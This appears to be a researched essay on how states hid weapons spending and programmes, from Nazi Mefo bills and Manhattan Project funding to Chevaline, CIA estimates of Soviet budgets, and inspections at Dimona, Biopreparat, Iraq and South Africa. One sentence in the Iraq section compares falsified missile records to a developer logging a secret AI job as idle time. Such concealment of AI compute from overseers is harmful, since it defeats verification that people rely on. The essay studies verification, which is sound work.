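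When an arms manufacturer delivered its goods, it received a Mefo bill, a written promise to pay in six months. It could sell the bill to any German bank for cash, and the bank could sell it on to the Reichsbank. The state guaranteed the bills, so banks accepted them even though Mefo had almost no money. When a bill fell due, the government usually extended it instead of paying. In effect, the central bank was lending to the state, although the law barred it from lending the government more than 100 million Reichsmarks directly.

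Prosecutors gave the figures at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders on 23 November 1945 (transcript on the history website PHDN, 1945). Mefo had a nominal capital of 1 million Reichsmarks, but by April 1938 the bills issued in its name came to 12 billion. Ordinary government bonds at the time came to about 19 billion. The Mefo bills did not appear in the budget or in the Reichsbank's published statements.

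A 1933 law let Hitler's government pass budgets without parliament, so parliament could not block the arms spending. The government kept the spending secret from other governments, and from Germans who might have worried about inflation if they had seen so large a deficit.

Every bank that bought a bill saw Mefo's name on it, and anyone who compared the value of the bills with the company's capital could have worked out that this was not ordinary trade. Rivals could tell that Germany was rearming, since Hitler announced an air force and conscription in March 1935, but the bills hid how much rearmament cost and how Germany was paying for it. According to the prosecutors, the government stopped issuing the bills in 1938 because it no longer saw any need to conceal its progress.

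The full account came out only after Germany had lost the war, as a prosecution case built from captured records and testimony. The transcript names the German state as guarantor of the bills, whereas the judgment, also on PHDN's site, describes five-year notes that the Reichsbank guaranteed. The tribunal acquitted Schacht. *In Search of the Reichsbank*, a scholarly chapter on the bank's history, warns that his trial shaped much of what people later believed about the bank.

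### The Manhattan Project and Congress

In the United States, Congress controls public spending, so the War Department had to get money for the atomic bomb from people it did not want to tell about the bomb. Robert Patterson, the department's second-ranking civilian, explained how it did this to his superior, Henry Stimson, in a February 1945 memo, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). The money came from two budget headings that Congress already knew, the Army's Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". When the department asked for more, officials told a House subcommittee in secret session that the sums were so large because of a project they could not describe.

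Two weeks before the memo, Patterson had asked another subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into the production fund. He told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions, but they did not object.

These members knew the cost but not what the money was for. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview about the funding, says that only seven or eight lawmakers knew the secret and that congressional leaders arranged to pass $800 million without telling the rest. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* reports that the leaders told other members the money was for the war effort and could not be questioned.

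The project was too large to go unnoticed. Patterson put its workforce at 120,000, and the department had trouble recruiting so many. Members of Congress heard from constituents about wasted money and expensive housing. Harry Truman's Senate committee, which investigated waste in war spending, decided to visit the plant near Pasco, Washington, but the department refused. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

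Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee that dealt with military spending, was harder to put off. He told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of what the department had spent on land, roads, housing and factories, and suggested that two senators and two congressmen visit the main sites. The breakdown could have helped Engel judge the stories about waste without revealing that the factories were making material for a bomb.

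Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, the day the United States dropped one on Hiroshima, and said the project had cost $2 billion. Secrecy arrangements had kept most of Congress from learning about the bomb, but Soviet intelligence already knew a good deal about it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, had been passing it secrets, and Britain charged him for this in 1950.

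Britain, a partner in the project, was just as secretive at home. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, by the historian Peter Hennessy, describes how Winston Churchill refused in March 1944 to tell even the ministers in charge of the army, navy and air force about it. Clement Attlee, his deputy in the wartime coalition, later said that he had known nothing about what the bomb would do. Yet in February 1945 Edward Appleton, who ran the government's scientific research department, talked about the bomb to the King's private secretary. Appleton was also confident that Germany had no such programme, and he turned out to be right. The work needed about ten acres of laboratories, he said, and Britain would certainly have known of them.

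### Attlee's £100 million

Attlee became prime minister in July 1945 and decided that Britain needed an atomic bomb of its own. In October 1946 his Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), Hugh Dalton, and another minister, Stafford Cripps, argued that the country could not afford the £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Attlee left both out of the January 1947 meeting at which he and five other ministers authorised work on the weapon, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*.

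The government gave Parliament only partial information. According to Hansard (1945), the official record of parliamentary debates, Attlee said that a research station at Harwell was likely to cost about £1 million to build and £500,000 a year to run, and that other developments would probably need substantial spending. In May 1948 his defence minister told the House of Commons that Britain was developing atomic weapons, and that it would not be in the public interest to say more. From then on, anyone who read Hansard knew that the programme existed but not what it cost.

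When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he asked how the previous government had secretly funded the atomic bomb, and officials briefed him that December. The British Academy lists the resulting correspondence on the project's financing among the files in the National Archives. In October 1952, after the first British test, an MP asked Churchill about the cost. He replied that he had been astonished to find that "well over £100 million" had been spent on the project without Parliament being made aware (Hansard, 1952).

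Another Conservative, Sir Herbert Williams, disagreed five days later. According to Hansard (1952), he pointed out that any member could have found exactly £100 million in the Ministry of Supply's published estimates for that year. This did not fully answer Churchill's complaint, because the estimates covered the current year and Churchill was talking about money that an earlier government had already spent. The estimates also showed how much the ministry wanted, but very little about what share of it would pay for a bomb.

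Churchill did not intend to publish more himself. He said he would follow the precedent Attlee had set, and so did later ministers. In 1956 a minister, Reginald Maudling, refused to say how much Britain had spent on nuclear weapons between 1951 and 1955 (Hansard, 1956). The next year he gave a total for atomic energy of about £340 million over five years, "exclusive of certain sums not disclosed for security reasons" (Hansard, 1957). The figure was therefore a minimum, and Maudling openly acknowledged that it was incomplete without saying how much was missing.

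### Chevaline

Britain's largest hidden programme was an upgrade to its submarine-launched Polaris missiles. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow that could shoot down incoming warheads. In 1967, under Harold Wilson, British officials began to study how to get past them. Edward Heath's government approved development in October 1973. Wilson continued it after returning to power in 1974, as did his successor, James Callaghan. The upgrade, eventually code-named Chevaline, added decoys and could manoeuvre its payload in space.

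Francis Pym, Margaret Thatcher's defence secretary, announced the Chevaline programme in the Commons on 24 January 1980. He called the debate the first there on nuclear weapons for 15 years (Hansard, 1980). He put the programme's cost at about £1,000 million. The estimates ministers had seen before then had risen steeply.

| When | Estimate | Who had it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | £50 million already spent | Officials working on the defence review |
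| July 1974 | About £170 million over ten years | Ministers on the Cabinet's defence committee |
| 1974 funding decision | £240 million, at 1974 prices | The government |
| 1977 | £810 million (£494 million at 1972 prices) | Callaghan and a small group of ministers |
| January 1980 | About £1,000 million (£530 million at 1972 prices) | Parliament and the public |

When peers asked about the increase in 1982, the government gave inflation as one reason (Hansard, 1982). Between 1977 and 1980 the estimate rose by 23% in cash terms but only 7% after inflation. Most of the real growth came before 1977. Retail prices rose by about a quarter between 1972 and 1974, so the £240 million of 1974 was worth roughly £190 million at 1972 prices. At those prices, the cost nearly tripled by 1980. Parliament had no chance to question the increase while it was happening.

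Most of the Cabinet was also poorly informed. In November 1974 Wilson told ministers that the planned improvements to Polaris were "relatively cheap" and did not amount to a new generation of missiles, which his party's manifesto had renounced in the election a month earlier. His description could be defended as accurate, since Chevaline went on the existing missiles, but it gave opponents little reason to ask for details.

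Michael Quinlan's *Introduction* gives three reasons for the secrecy. Governments did not want to inform the Soviet Union too early. Labour leaders also wanted to avoid a fight with Cabinet colleagues who opposed nuclear weapons. Finally, the project might have failed, and Britain would then have had to admit to Moscow that it could not provide an upgrade it had said British missiles needed. Quinlan later became the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence and was sympathetic to the programme, which makes his admission about the Cabinet more persuasive.

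The money for Chevaline was inside the defence budget that Parliament approved each year. A minister told the Lords, in a written answer in Hansard (1980), that it came under Vote 2 of Class I, a broad heading in the official estimates. Spread over 1973 to 1980, £1,000 million averages well over £100 million a year, which a defence budget of several billion pounds could absorb without looking odd. The total that Parliament voted could be correct, then, without anyone being able to tell from it that Chevaline existed.

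There had been hints. Britain exploded a nuclear device under the Nevada desert in May 1974, and American companies worked on the missile. In June 1979, seven months before the announcement, Pym said that the government would continue "the programme to modernise the present Polaris force" (Hansard, 1979). A member who noticed the phrase could have asked what the programme was and what it cost, though previous governments had avoided answering such questions for years.

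After announcing the total, Pym refused to break it down by year because the pattern would reveal the project's timetable, according to Hansard (1980). Spending on a weapon typically rises as development gets going and falls as it ends, so yearly figures would have helped the Soviet Union estimate when the missiles would enter service. But in the same answer Pym said that spending was past its peak and development was nearly complete, which revealed part of the timetable.

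### What the auditors were allowed to see

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments have spent the money Parliament gave them, took up Chevaline in its ninth report of the 1981–82 session. The Ministry of Defence gave the committee an estimate of about £1,000 million. According to a later answer in Hansard, that figure added past spending at each year's prices to future spending at September 1980 prices. The total is hard to compare with other figures because a pound bought far more in 1974 than in 1980.

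The original Polaris programme shows how misleading such comparisons can be. It cost about £330 million between 1963 and 1972, around a third of Chevaline's total, but a minister gave a rough estimate that price and exchange-rate changes would have raised that about tenfold by 1984–85 (Hansard, 1985). Chevaline's total stayed close to the 1980 figure. The government still gave it as about £1,000 million in March 1983, when the system had been in service since the previous summer (Hansard, 1983).

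The ministry later sent the committee a confidential statement each year on its major projects, so members could examine large programmes without making the details public. But a memorandum attached to the report on Chevaline had warned that the national interest might sometimes require the government to withhold information even from the committee. When an MP asked about this, the defence secretary replied that he understood the Comptroller and Auditor General, Parliament's chief auditor, would expect in such cases to consult the committee's chairman about anything the auditor would normally report (Hansard, 1987). By 1990 the ministry said more plainly that it told the National Audit Office, which the chief auditor runs, about the most secret projects, but did not tell the committee (Hansard, 1990).

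That gives at least one body outside the ministry the right to know that a project exists, a right nobody outside had for most of Chevaline's development. But the auditors could see problems that they might not be able to describe to the members who could act on them. In its report on the ministry's 2024–25 accounts, the committee complains that Parliament still receives too little information on nuclear spending (UK Defence Journal, *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*). That spending was £10.9 billion in the year, or 18% of the defence budget.

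### Counting Soviet forces and pricing them

Even a minister who wanted to publish all defence spending would have had to decide what to include. Britain's budget was public, but in 1960 Emanuel Shinwell, a former defence minister, complained that the country claimed to spend £1,500 million or £1,600 million on defence when the real figure was £1,800 million, a difference of at least £200 million, or more than a tenth. The government replied that it is not easy to decide what counts as defence spending (Hansard, 1960).

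The problem was far worse for anyone studying the Soviet Union, which published its defence budget as a single line with no breakdown. Through the 1970s the published figure stayed between about 17 and 18 billion roubles, and fell slightly, while the country built missiles, submarines and aircraft that Western governments could see. US officials did not believe the figure covered the whole cost.

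The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) therefore built up its own estimate from the forces themselves. Its analysts used satellite photographs, intercepted messages and other intelligence to count what the Soviet Union had and what it was making, from divisions of troops to individual types of ship. They then put a price on each item and added everything up:

estimated spending = sum of (quantity of each item × price of each item)

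This became known as the building-block method. The CIA did the calculation in both dollars and roubles. For the dollar figure, it estimated what it would cost the United States to buy the same equipment, pay the same number of people and run the same operations. The rouble figure was an estimate of what these things cost the Soviet government. Dividing the rouble total by an estimate of the whole Soviet economy gave the "burden", the share of national output that went to defence.

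The counts were the strongest part, at least for large objects such as submarines and missile silos. Research and development was the weakest, because analysts could not count a laboratory's output from a satellite. Rouble prices were also hard to find. The analysts had some genuine Soviet prices, but for many items they converted a dollar cost using a ratio for that type of goods.

An invented example shows how much the rouble estimate depends on the ratio. Suppose a factory made 2,000 tanks in a year, and each would have cost $500,000 to build in the United States. The dollar estimate would be $1 billion. If analysts thought that a rouble bought as much as $2 in tank production, they would estimate the Soviet cost at 500 million roubles. If they later decided that a rouble bought only as much as $1, their estimate for the same tanks would double to 1 billion roubles.

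### The revision of 1976

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from 6–8% to 11–13%. Its new estimate of defence spending in 1975 was 50–55 billion roubles at 1970 prices, about twice its earlier estimate and roughly three times the published Soviet defence budget.

The CIA explained that most of the increase in its estimate came from new evidence about prices, which showed that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had thought. The Soviet Union had about as many weapons as the earlier estimates had allowed for, but it was using a far larger share of its economy to make them. The doubled figure did not mean that the military threat had doubled. If anything, the Soviet economy was weaker than the CIA had believed, because it needed twice the resources to produce the same weapons.

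Noel Firth and James Noren, two former CIA officials who worked on the estimates, defend them in their history of the work, *Soviet Defense Spending* (1998). Their account is informed but not independent. Critics attacked the method from both sides.

In *Are the Soviets Really Outspending the U.S. on Defense?* (1980), the economist Franklyn Holzman argued that comparing the two countries in dollars made Soviet spending look too high. The Soviet Union paid its millions of conscripts very little and used a lot of manpower because it was cheap. Pricing those soldiers at American wages made the force look extremely expensive. When the United States ended conscription in 1973 and relied on better-paid volunteers, the rise in American pay pushed up the dollar estimate of Soviet spending, even if nothing in the Soviet Union had changed. A comparison in roubles tends to make American spending look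 too high instead, because advanced American equipment would have been very costly for Soviet industry to make.

Steven Rosefielde argued in *False Science* (1982) that the CIA's estimate of Soviet defence spending was too low. He thought its method missed improvements in quality, so the CIA could count a new, more capable aircraft at close to the old one's price. In 1983 the CIA instead lowered its estimate of growth. It concluded that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, about half its previous estimate, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all.

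Outsiders could not settle these disputes, because the best intelligence was secret and no true figure existed to compare with the estimates. Errors in counting weapons were easier to correct than errors in estimating their cost, because a later photograph could show whether a submarine was there.

### What Gorbachev disclosed

The published Soviet defence budget for 1989 was 20.2 billion roubles. On 30 May that year Mikhail Gorbachev told the new Soviet legislature that military spending was really 77.3 billion, nearly four times as much. His prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, gave a breakdown soon afterwards.

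| Item | Billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Weapons and equipment | 32.6 |
| Personnel and upkeep of the forces | 20.2 |
| Research and development | 15.3 |
| Military construction | 4.6 |
| Pensions | 2.3 |
| Other | 2.3 |

The second line equals the old published budget. On this account, the earlier figure was correct but incomplete, because it covered the cost of paying and maintaining the forces but left out weapons.

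Gorbachev's disclosure was new information mainly to Soviet citizens and deputies, who for decades had known less about their country's military spending than the CIA did. American analysts had long assumed that the true figure was several times the published one, and many thought 77.3 billion roubles was still too low. By the late 1980s the CIA estimated military spending at 15–17% of national output, while Gorbachev's figure implied closer to 8 or 9%.

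Part of the difference had an innocent explanation. The Soviet state set the prices its arms factories charged and subsidised the materials they used, so the defence ministry could pay the full official price for a tank and still cover only part of its cost to the economy. Soviet leaders may not have known the total themselves. In April 1990 Gorbachev put military spending at 18% of national income, a narrower measure of the economy. That share seemed too high to fit the figure he had given a year earlier.

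### Limits on budgets

Diplomats hoped to use military budgets in arms control long before anyone could measure them. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each cut their military budgets by 10% and give part of the savings to poorer countries. The General Assembly approved the idea, but Western governments would not act on it while the Soviet Union published only one line on its own military spending.

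The Soviet Union's published military budget for 1989 was 20.2 billion roubles, but Gorbachev later disclosed a total of 77.3 billion. A 10% cut in the published budget would have been about 2 billion roubles, or 2.6% of the disclosed total. The government could have made that cut by moving the money to another heading, without giving up any weapons.

Supporters of the idea first wanted to make budgets comparable. In 1980, after trials with a small group of volunteers, the General Assembly adopted a standard form for reporting military expenditure. The form is a grid whose rows list what a state buys, such as personnel, operations, weapons, construction and research, and whose columns list the forces it buys them for, such as land, naval, air and strategic forces. A state that fills in the whole grid has to show where its research money went and cannot just report a single total.

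Reporting is voluntary. The Soviet Union first took part in 1990, after Gorbachev had given his figure. Participation peaked at 81 states in 2002, fewer than half of the UN's members, and later fell. The UN publishes what governments send but does not audit it. The form can reveal an inconsistency, such as a state reporting new warships but almost no naval purchases, and give other governments something specific to ask about, but it cannot show that a government left nothing out.

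Abraham Becker, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did much of its research for the US government, examined whether states could go further and agree on binding limits. In *Military Expenditure Limitation for Arms Control* (1977), he found serious difficulties in defining military spending, comparing it across currencies and verifying the result.

An agreement to limit military spending has to define whether the limit covers civilian spending that serves the military. A civilian ministry may pay for roads that tanks will use, and a space agency may launch satellites for the army. Excluding such spending encourages governments to shift military costs into civilian budgets, but including it requires inspectors to examine much of the civilian budget too.

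Prices cause a different problem. A spending limit has to rise with inflation, or it becomes tighter every year, so the parties need to agree on a price index for weapons. A state that sets its own prices could lower the official price of a tank and buy more tanks under the same limit, and its accounts would still be correct.

An inspector would then have to check the reported figures against independent evidence. The CIA's building-block estimates were the most thorough attempt at this, but a single revision in 1976 had doubled them. A method with errors that large could not detect a 10% cut. To narrow the error, inspectors would have needed contracts, factory prices and detailed accounts from inside the Soviet military, which such a secretive state was very unlikely to hand over. Even accounts like those American companies give their investors would have provided far more detail than the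 single line the Soviet Union published.

The two superpowers never agreed to cap their military spending. They accepted limits only on things they could count from outside. A 1972 treaty restricted each side to 200 launchers for anti-missile defence, and each could use its own satellites to look for more. The treaty did not cover the launchers' cost, which neither side needed to know.

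## Official assurances about weapons programmes, and what inspectors found

Governments can count missile launchers in satellite images, but they cannot tell from the images what a reactor is for or what a laboratory is growing. For that, they have had to take each other's word or get permission to look inside. Israel, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all gave assurances about weapons programmes they had kept secret, and checks on those assurances had different results in each case.

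### Israel: guests at Dimona

In the late 1950s Israel began building a nuclear reactor near the town of Dimona with French help. Uranium-fuelled reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in a bomb once a chemical plant has extracted it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. American visitors to Dimona in the 1960s looked for a reprocessing plant.

Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told President Kennedy in May 1961 that the Dimona reactor was solely for peaceful purposes, and that Israel planned to build a small reprocessing plant in three or four years to make reactor fuel. American scientists had toured the site that month and concluded that the reactor was "of the scope and peaceful character previously described", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, which gets government files declassified. Cohen and Burr, in *Kennedy, Dimona and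 the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, call the tours of 1961 and 1962 "stage-managed".

In 1963 Kennedy asked for full-access visits twice a year and warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information. Ben-Gurion offered annual visits like the earlier ones, according to a State Department memo in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, agreed only to "periodic visits".

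*How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) reconstructs an American inspection of Dimona from declassified files. In January 1964 the American team spent about 11 hours at the site and believed it had inspected every significant facility. The Israelis said they had postponed the reprocessing plant indefinitely and showed the team the empty space where it would have gone. The team concluded that Israel would need two or three years to build a bomb after deciding to do so, because it would have to construct the plant first.

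American officials then relied on that conclusion in their own estimates. When Eshkol asked to postpone the next visit until after an election in November 1965, they calculated that the reactor could make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium in two years without a visit, enough for up to two test devices. They still assumed that Israel had no way to extract the plutonium.

Before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for two days on site, full access to the facilities and operating records, independent measurements of the reactor's output, and the right to check where any plutonium had gone. Eshkol refused and said the Americans had to come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'". Washington did not press him. On 30 January the team got about ten hours and did not see inside every building. Its hosts ruled that questions about uranium bought abroad were outside the scope of the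 visit. The team reported "no near-term possibility" of a weapons programme but advised further visits at least once a year.

Nine American teams visited Dimona between 1961 and 1969 without learning that the site had a six-storey underground reprocessing plant, supplied by the French firm Saint-Gobain. Eshkol told senior ministers in September 1963 that he was afraid the visitors would find it. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported, citing anonymous Israeli sources, that the visitors saw a fake control room. The French journalist Pierre Péan dates the plant's completion to about 1965 and the first plutonium to late 1965 or 1966. By the June 1967 war, Israel had assembled two nuclear devices.

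Some American officials suspected that Dimona was a weapons project. They knew that Israel had bought uranium from Argentina and that a French company was developing a missile for it that could carry a nuclear warhead. Robert Webber, the science attaché at the embassy in Tel Aviv, thought the inspectors were badly underestimating Dimona. US intelligence concluded in the 1970s that Israel had the bomb. The public learned about the plant only in 1986, 25 years after the first visit, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, described it to the *Sunday Times*. Francis Perrin, the former head of France's atomic energy commission, then confirmed that the complex had been a weapons project from the start.

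Cohen and Burr think the terms that Eshkol rejected might have given the Americans a "fighting chance". An inspector who knew how long the reactor had run, and at what power, could have calculated how much plutonium its fuel contained and asked to see the spent rods. If rods were missing, the inspector could have inferred that somebody was probably reprocessing them, even without finding the reprocessing plant. The check would not have worked in January 1965, because reprocessing had not begun, but it might have worked on later visits if the operating records were genuine.

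### The Soviet Union: Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

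By then the Soviet Union had Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that it presented as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did some of that work, but it also developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, where the army had a biological laboratory. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. The KGB, the security service, had taken the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the same explanation to American scientists, and some, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

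Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had disobeyed the KGB by secretly keeping tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to interview survivors and victims' families and find out where each person had been in early April. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, which he and his colleagues published in 1994, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Settling the case took 15 years and depended on the evidence the pathologists had kept.

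Sverdlovsk was an army site, so even a full account of the accident would have revealed little about Biopreparat. Information about Biopreparat came instead from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a far larger programme than Western intelligence had suspected. Britain and the United States confronted Soviet leaders, who denied the programme existed but allowed a joint team to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

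David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories, and argued over access to a chamber for testing the explosive release of germs. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. These tours were also by invitation, but the visitors knew what to ask because they had Pasechnik's account.

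In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme and that Russia had inherited it, and he banned the work by decree. Russia's formal declaration to the UN that year dated the programme from 1946 to March 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Britain and the United States considered the declaration incomplete.

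In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed on the trilateral process. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, and visits to military sites would follow once they had settled the rules. British and American teams saw several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in Britain and the United States, including drug company plants. The governments never agreed on rules for the military laboratories, and the process had collapsed by the mid-1990s. No trilateral team entered the laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Russia had admitted that it had a biological weapons programme, but the visits could not establish how much of it had stopped.

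### Iraq: a false denial exposed

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council required it to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and longer-range missiles and let inspectors supervise their destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest and could go anywhere in the country to do so. In April 1991 Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons. It later admitted to a small defensive research programme of ten people who had written ten papers.

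UNSCOM tested that claim with material accounting, which compares everything a state acquired with everything it can explain:

unexplained material = imported + produced − used − destroyed − still in store

In their April 1995 report to the United Nations, UNSCOM's inspectors used suppliers' information to show that an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients that laboratories feed to bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said the media were for hospitals, which by its own figures used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five.

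Hospitals buy media in packs of up to a kilogram, because an opened pack soon spoils, but the agency's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had bought kinds suited to growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, not the kinds that hospitals use most. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but the health ministry ordered a few kilograms of two of these media for itself only months after the agency had bought more than two tonnes of them.

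UNSCOM found 22 tonnes of the growth media still in store. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the media and the paperwork. It produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. The missing 17 tonnes did not prove that Iraq had made weapons, and UNSCOM claimed only a "high risk" that Iraq had used the media to produce biological agents.

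On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but denied putting any germs into weapons. It repeated that denial in a "full, final and complete" declaration on 4 August. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi ministers invited the inspectors back, blamed Kamel for hiding everything, and on 17 August admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes these events and the large cache of documents that UNSCOM collected on 20 August from a farm that had belonged to Kamel.

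Iraq admitted to the programme five weeks before Kamel left, after inspectors had confronted it with the growth media, though people often credit him with exposing it. His departure led Iraq to disclose the weapons themselves, along with more advanced work on the nerve agent VX and on missile engines.

Iraq falsified its material balance for missiles to hide that it was making its own engines. It declared that it had unilaterally destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, six more than the true number of 83. A developer that logged a secret AI job as idle time would be falsifying its compute records in a similar way.

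Two months earlier, in June, UNSCOM had been fairly satisfied about Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons. *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities* reports that UNSCOM told the Security Council the remaining gaps did not suggest an effort to hide a programme for keeping banned weapons. Iraq turned out to be deceiving UNSCOM about both its missiles and its chemical weapons. But the June judgement was about whether Iraq was keeping weapons, and later evidence suggests that it was roughly right.

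### Iraq: a true denial that few believed

Kamel had also told UNSCOM, in an interview in Jordan on 22 August 1995, that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. Governments paid much more attention to what he revealed about the past than to this claim. The interview transcript did not become public until 2003.

The destruction was hard to confirm because Iraq had done much of it secretly in 1991, without inspectors, and had then tried to erase the evidence. In January 1999, in its final accounting to the United Nations (1999), UNSCOM wrote that it could not present a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for how much Iraq had made or how much it had destroyed. Inspectors had left the country the month before.

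A US intelligence estimate of October 2002 treated this uncertainty as a sign of hidden weapons. In *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, the Senate intelligence committee quotes the estimate as saying that the nature and amounts of "Iraq's stored BW material" remained unresolved, which assumed that Iraq had a store. UNSCOM had been unable to show that the material was gone, which is not the same as finding evidence that Iraq still had it.

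Inspectors from UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, returned on 27 November 2002. In December Iraq again declared that it had no banned weapons. The inspectors found no stockpiles, but they found that an Iraqi missile, the Al Samud II, flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and they began supervising the destruction of these missiles. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

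The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government set up, then searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group reported that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, although it kept working towards a future capability until the mid-1990s. The group judged that Saddam had wanted to rebuild chemical and nuclear capabilities once sanctions ended, but it found no sign that he had started.

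Iraq's central claim in 2002 was true, but its declaration was not fully honest. Iraq had never told the UN about poison laboratories run by its intelligence service, and an official had kept some bacterial samples. Until the invasion, it also gave the UN false information about how it had disposed of its biological agents, although the agents were probably gone.

The investigators had advantages no inspector could expect, including captured files and months of interviews with imprisoned ministers, but gaps remained. By then Iraq had changed its declared total of biological bombs from 166 to 157. The investigators could account for the destruction of at least 132, so up to 25 might still be in the ground. They never documented what happened to all the bulk agent. Charles Duelfer, who led the search, said the Iraqi government had avoided keeping written records, according to PBS (2004). He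 also said that letting inspectors back in had been a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles.

In 2006 the CIA reviewed why it had misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Security Archive (2012) obtained the review six years later, and Time published the unredacted passages. Iraq had followed a pattern the CIA called "cheat and retreat", in which it lied until inspectors caught it and then admitted only what they could prove. When Iraq became more open after 1995, analysts took each new admission as further proof that it could hide things. The review concluded that analysts give a great deal of weight to a state's proven skill at deception. The CIA's analysts had some reason to do so because Iraq had fooled them before, but as a result nothing Iraq could plausibly have said in 2002 would have persuaded them.

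### South Africa: opening the books

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, which obliged it to declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA verify the declaration. It did not have to disclose how it had used the material in the past, and it chose not to. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the inventory was complete.

IAEA inspectors worked in South Africa for about a year without official confirmation that there had ever been a bomb, though they suspected it, partly because of the stock of weapons-grade uranium metal. In September 1992, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* reported no evidence that the list of sites or the inventory was incomplete. The inspectors had asked to visit Vastrap, a target range in the Kalahari Desert, and described a corrugated metal building there with a large concrete ramp on its floor. They found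 no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there.

That was literally correct, because no test had taken place. But the report does not mention the two shafts at Vastrap that South Africa had dug for nuclear tests in the 1970s. An inspector could visit the right site with full permission and still miss its purpose.

President F. W. de Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had completed six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had kept quiet partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

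The IAEA now had to establish whether six devices and a core were all there had been. A weapon can be hidden in a cupboard, so the inspectors concentrated on the uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. An enrichment plant raises that share in part of the material and leaves the rest as "depleted" waste. The total amount of uranium-235 does not change in the process, so:

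uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + in the depleted waste + losses

If the right-hand side is smaller, the plant may have made undeclared enriched uranium. The inspectors' first calculation showed such a gap for the pilot plant that produced the bomb material. The operators had measured the enriched product carefully but had no proper system for measuring the depleted waste, because it was worth so little.

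A small error in measuring a plant's waste can amount to a lot of uranium-235. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and leaves 99 tonnes of waste. If the operators think the waste contains 0.45% uranium-235 and the true figure is 0.46%, they will underestimate the uranium-235 in it by about 10 kilograms. A plant that processed several times as much could have an error the size of a bomb's core without anyone cheating.

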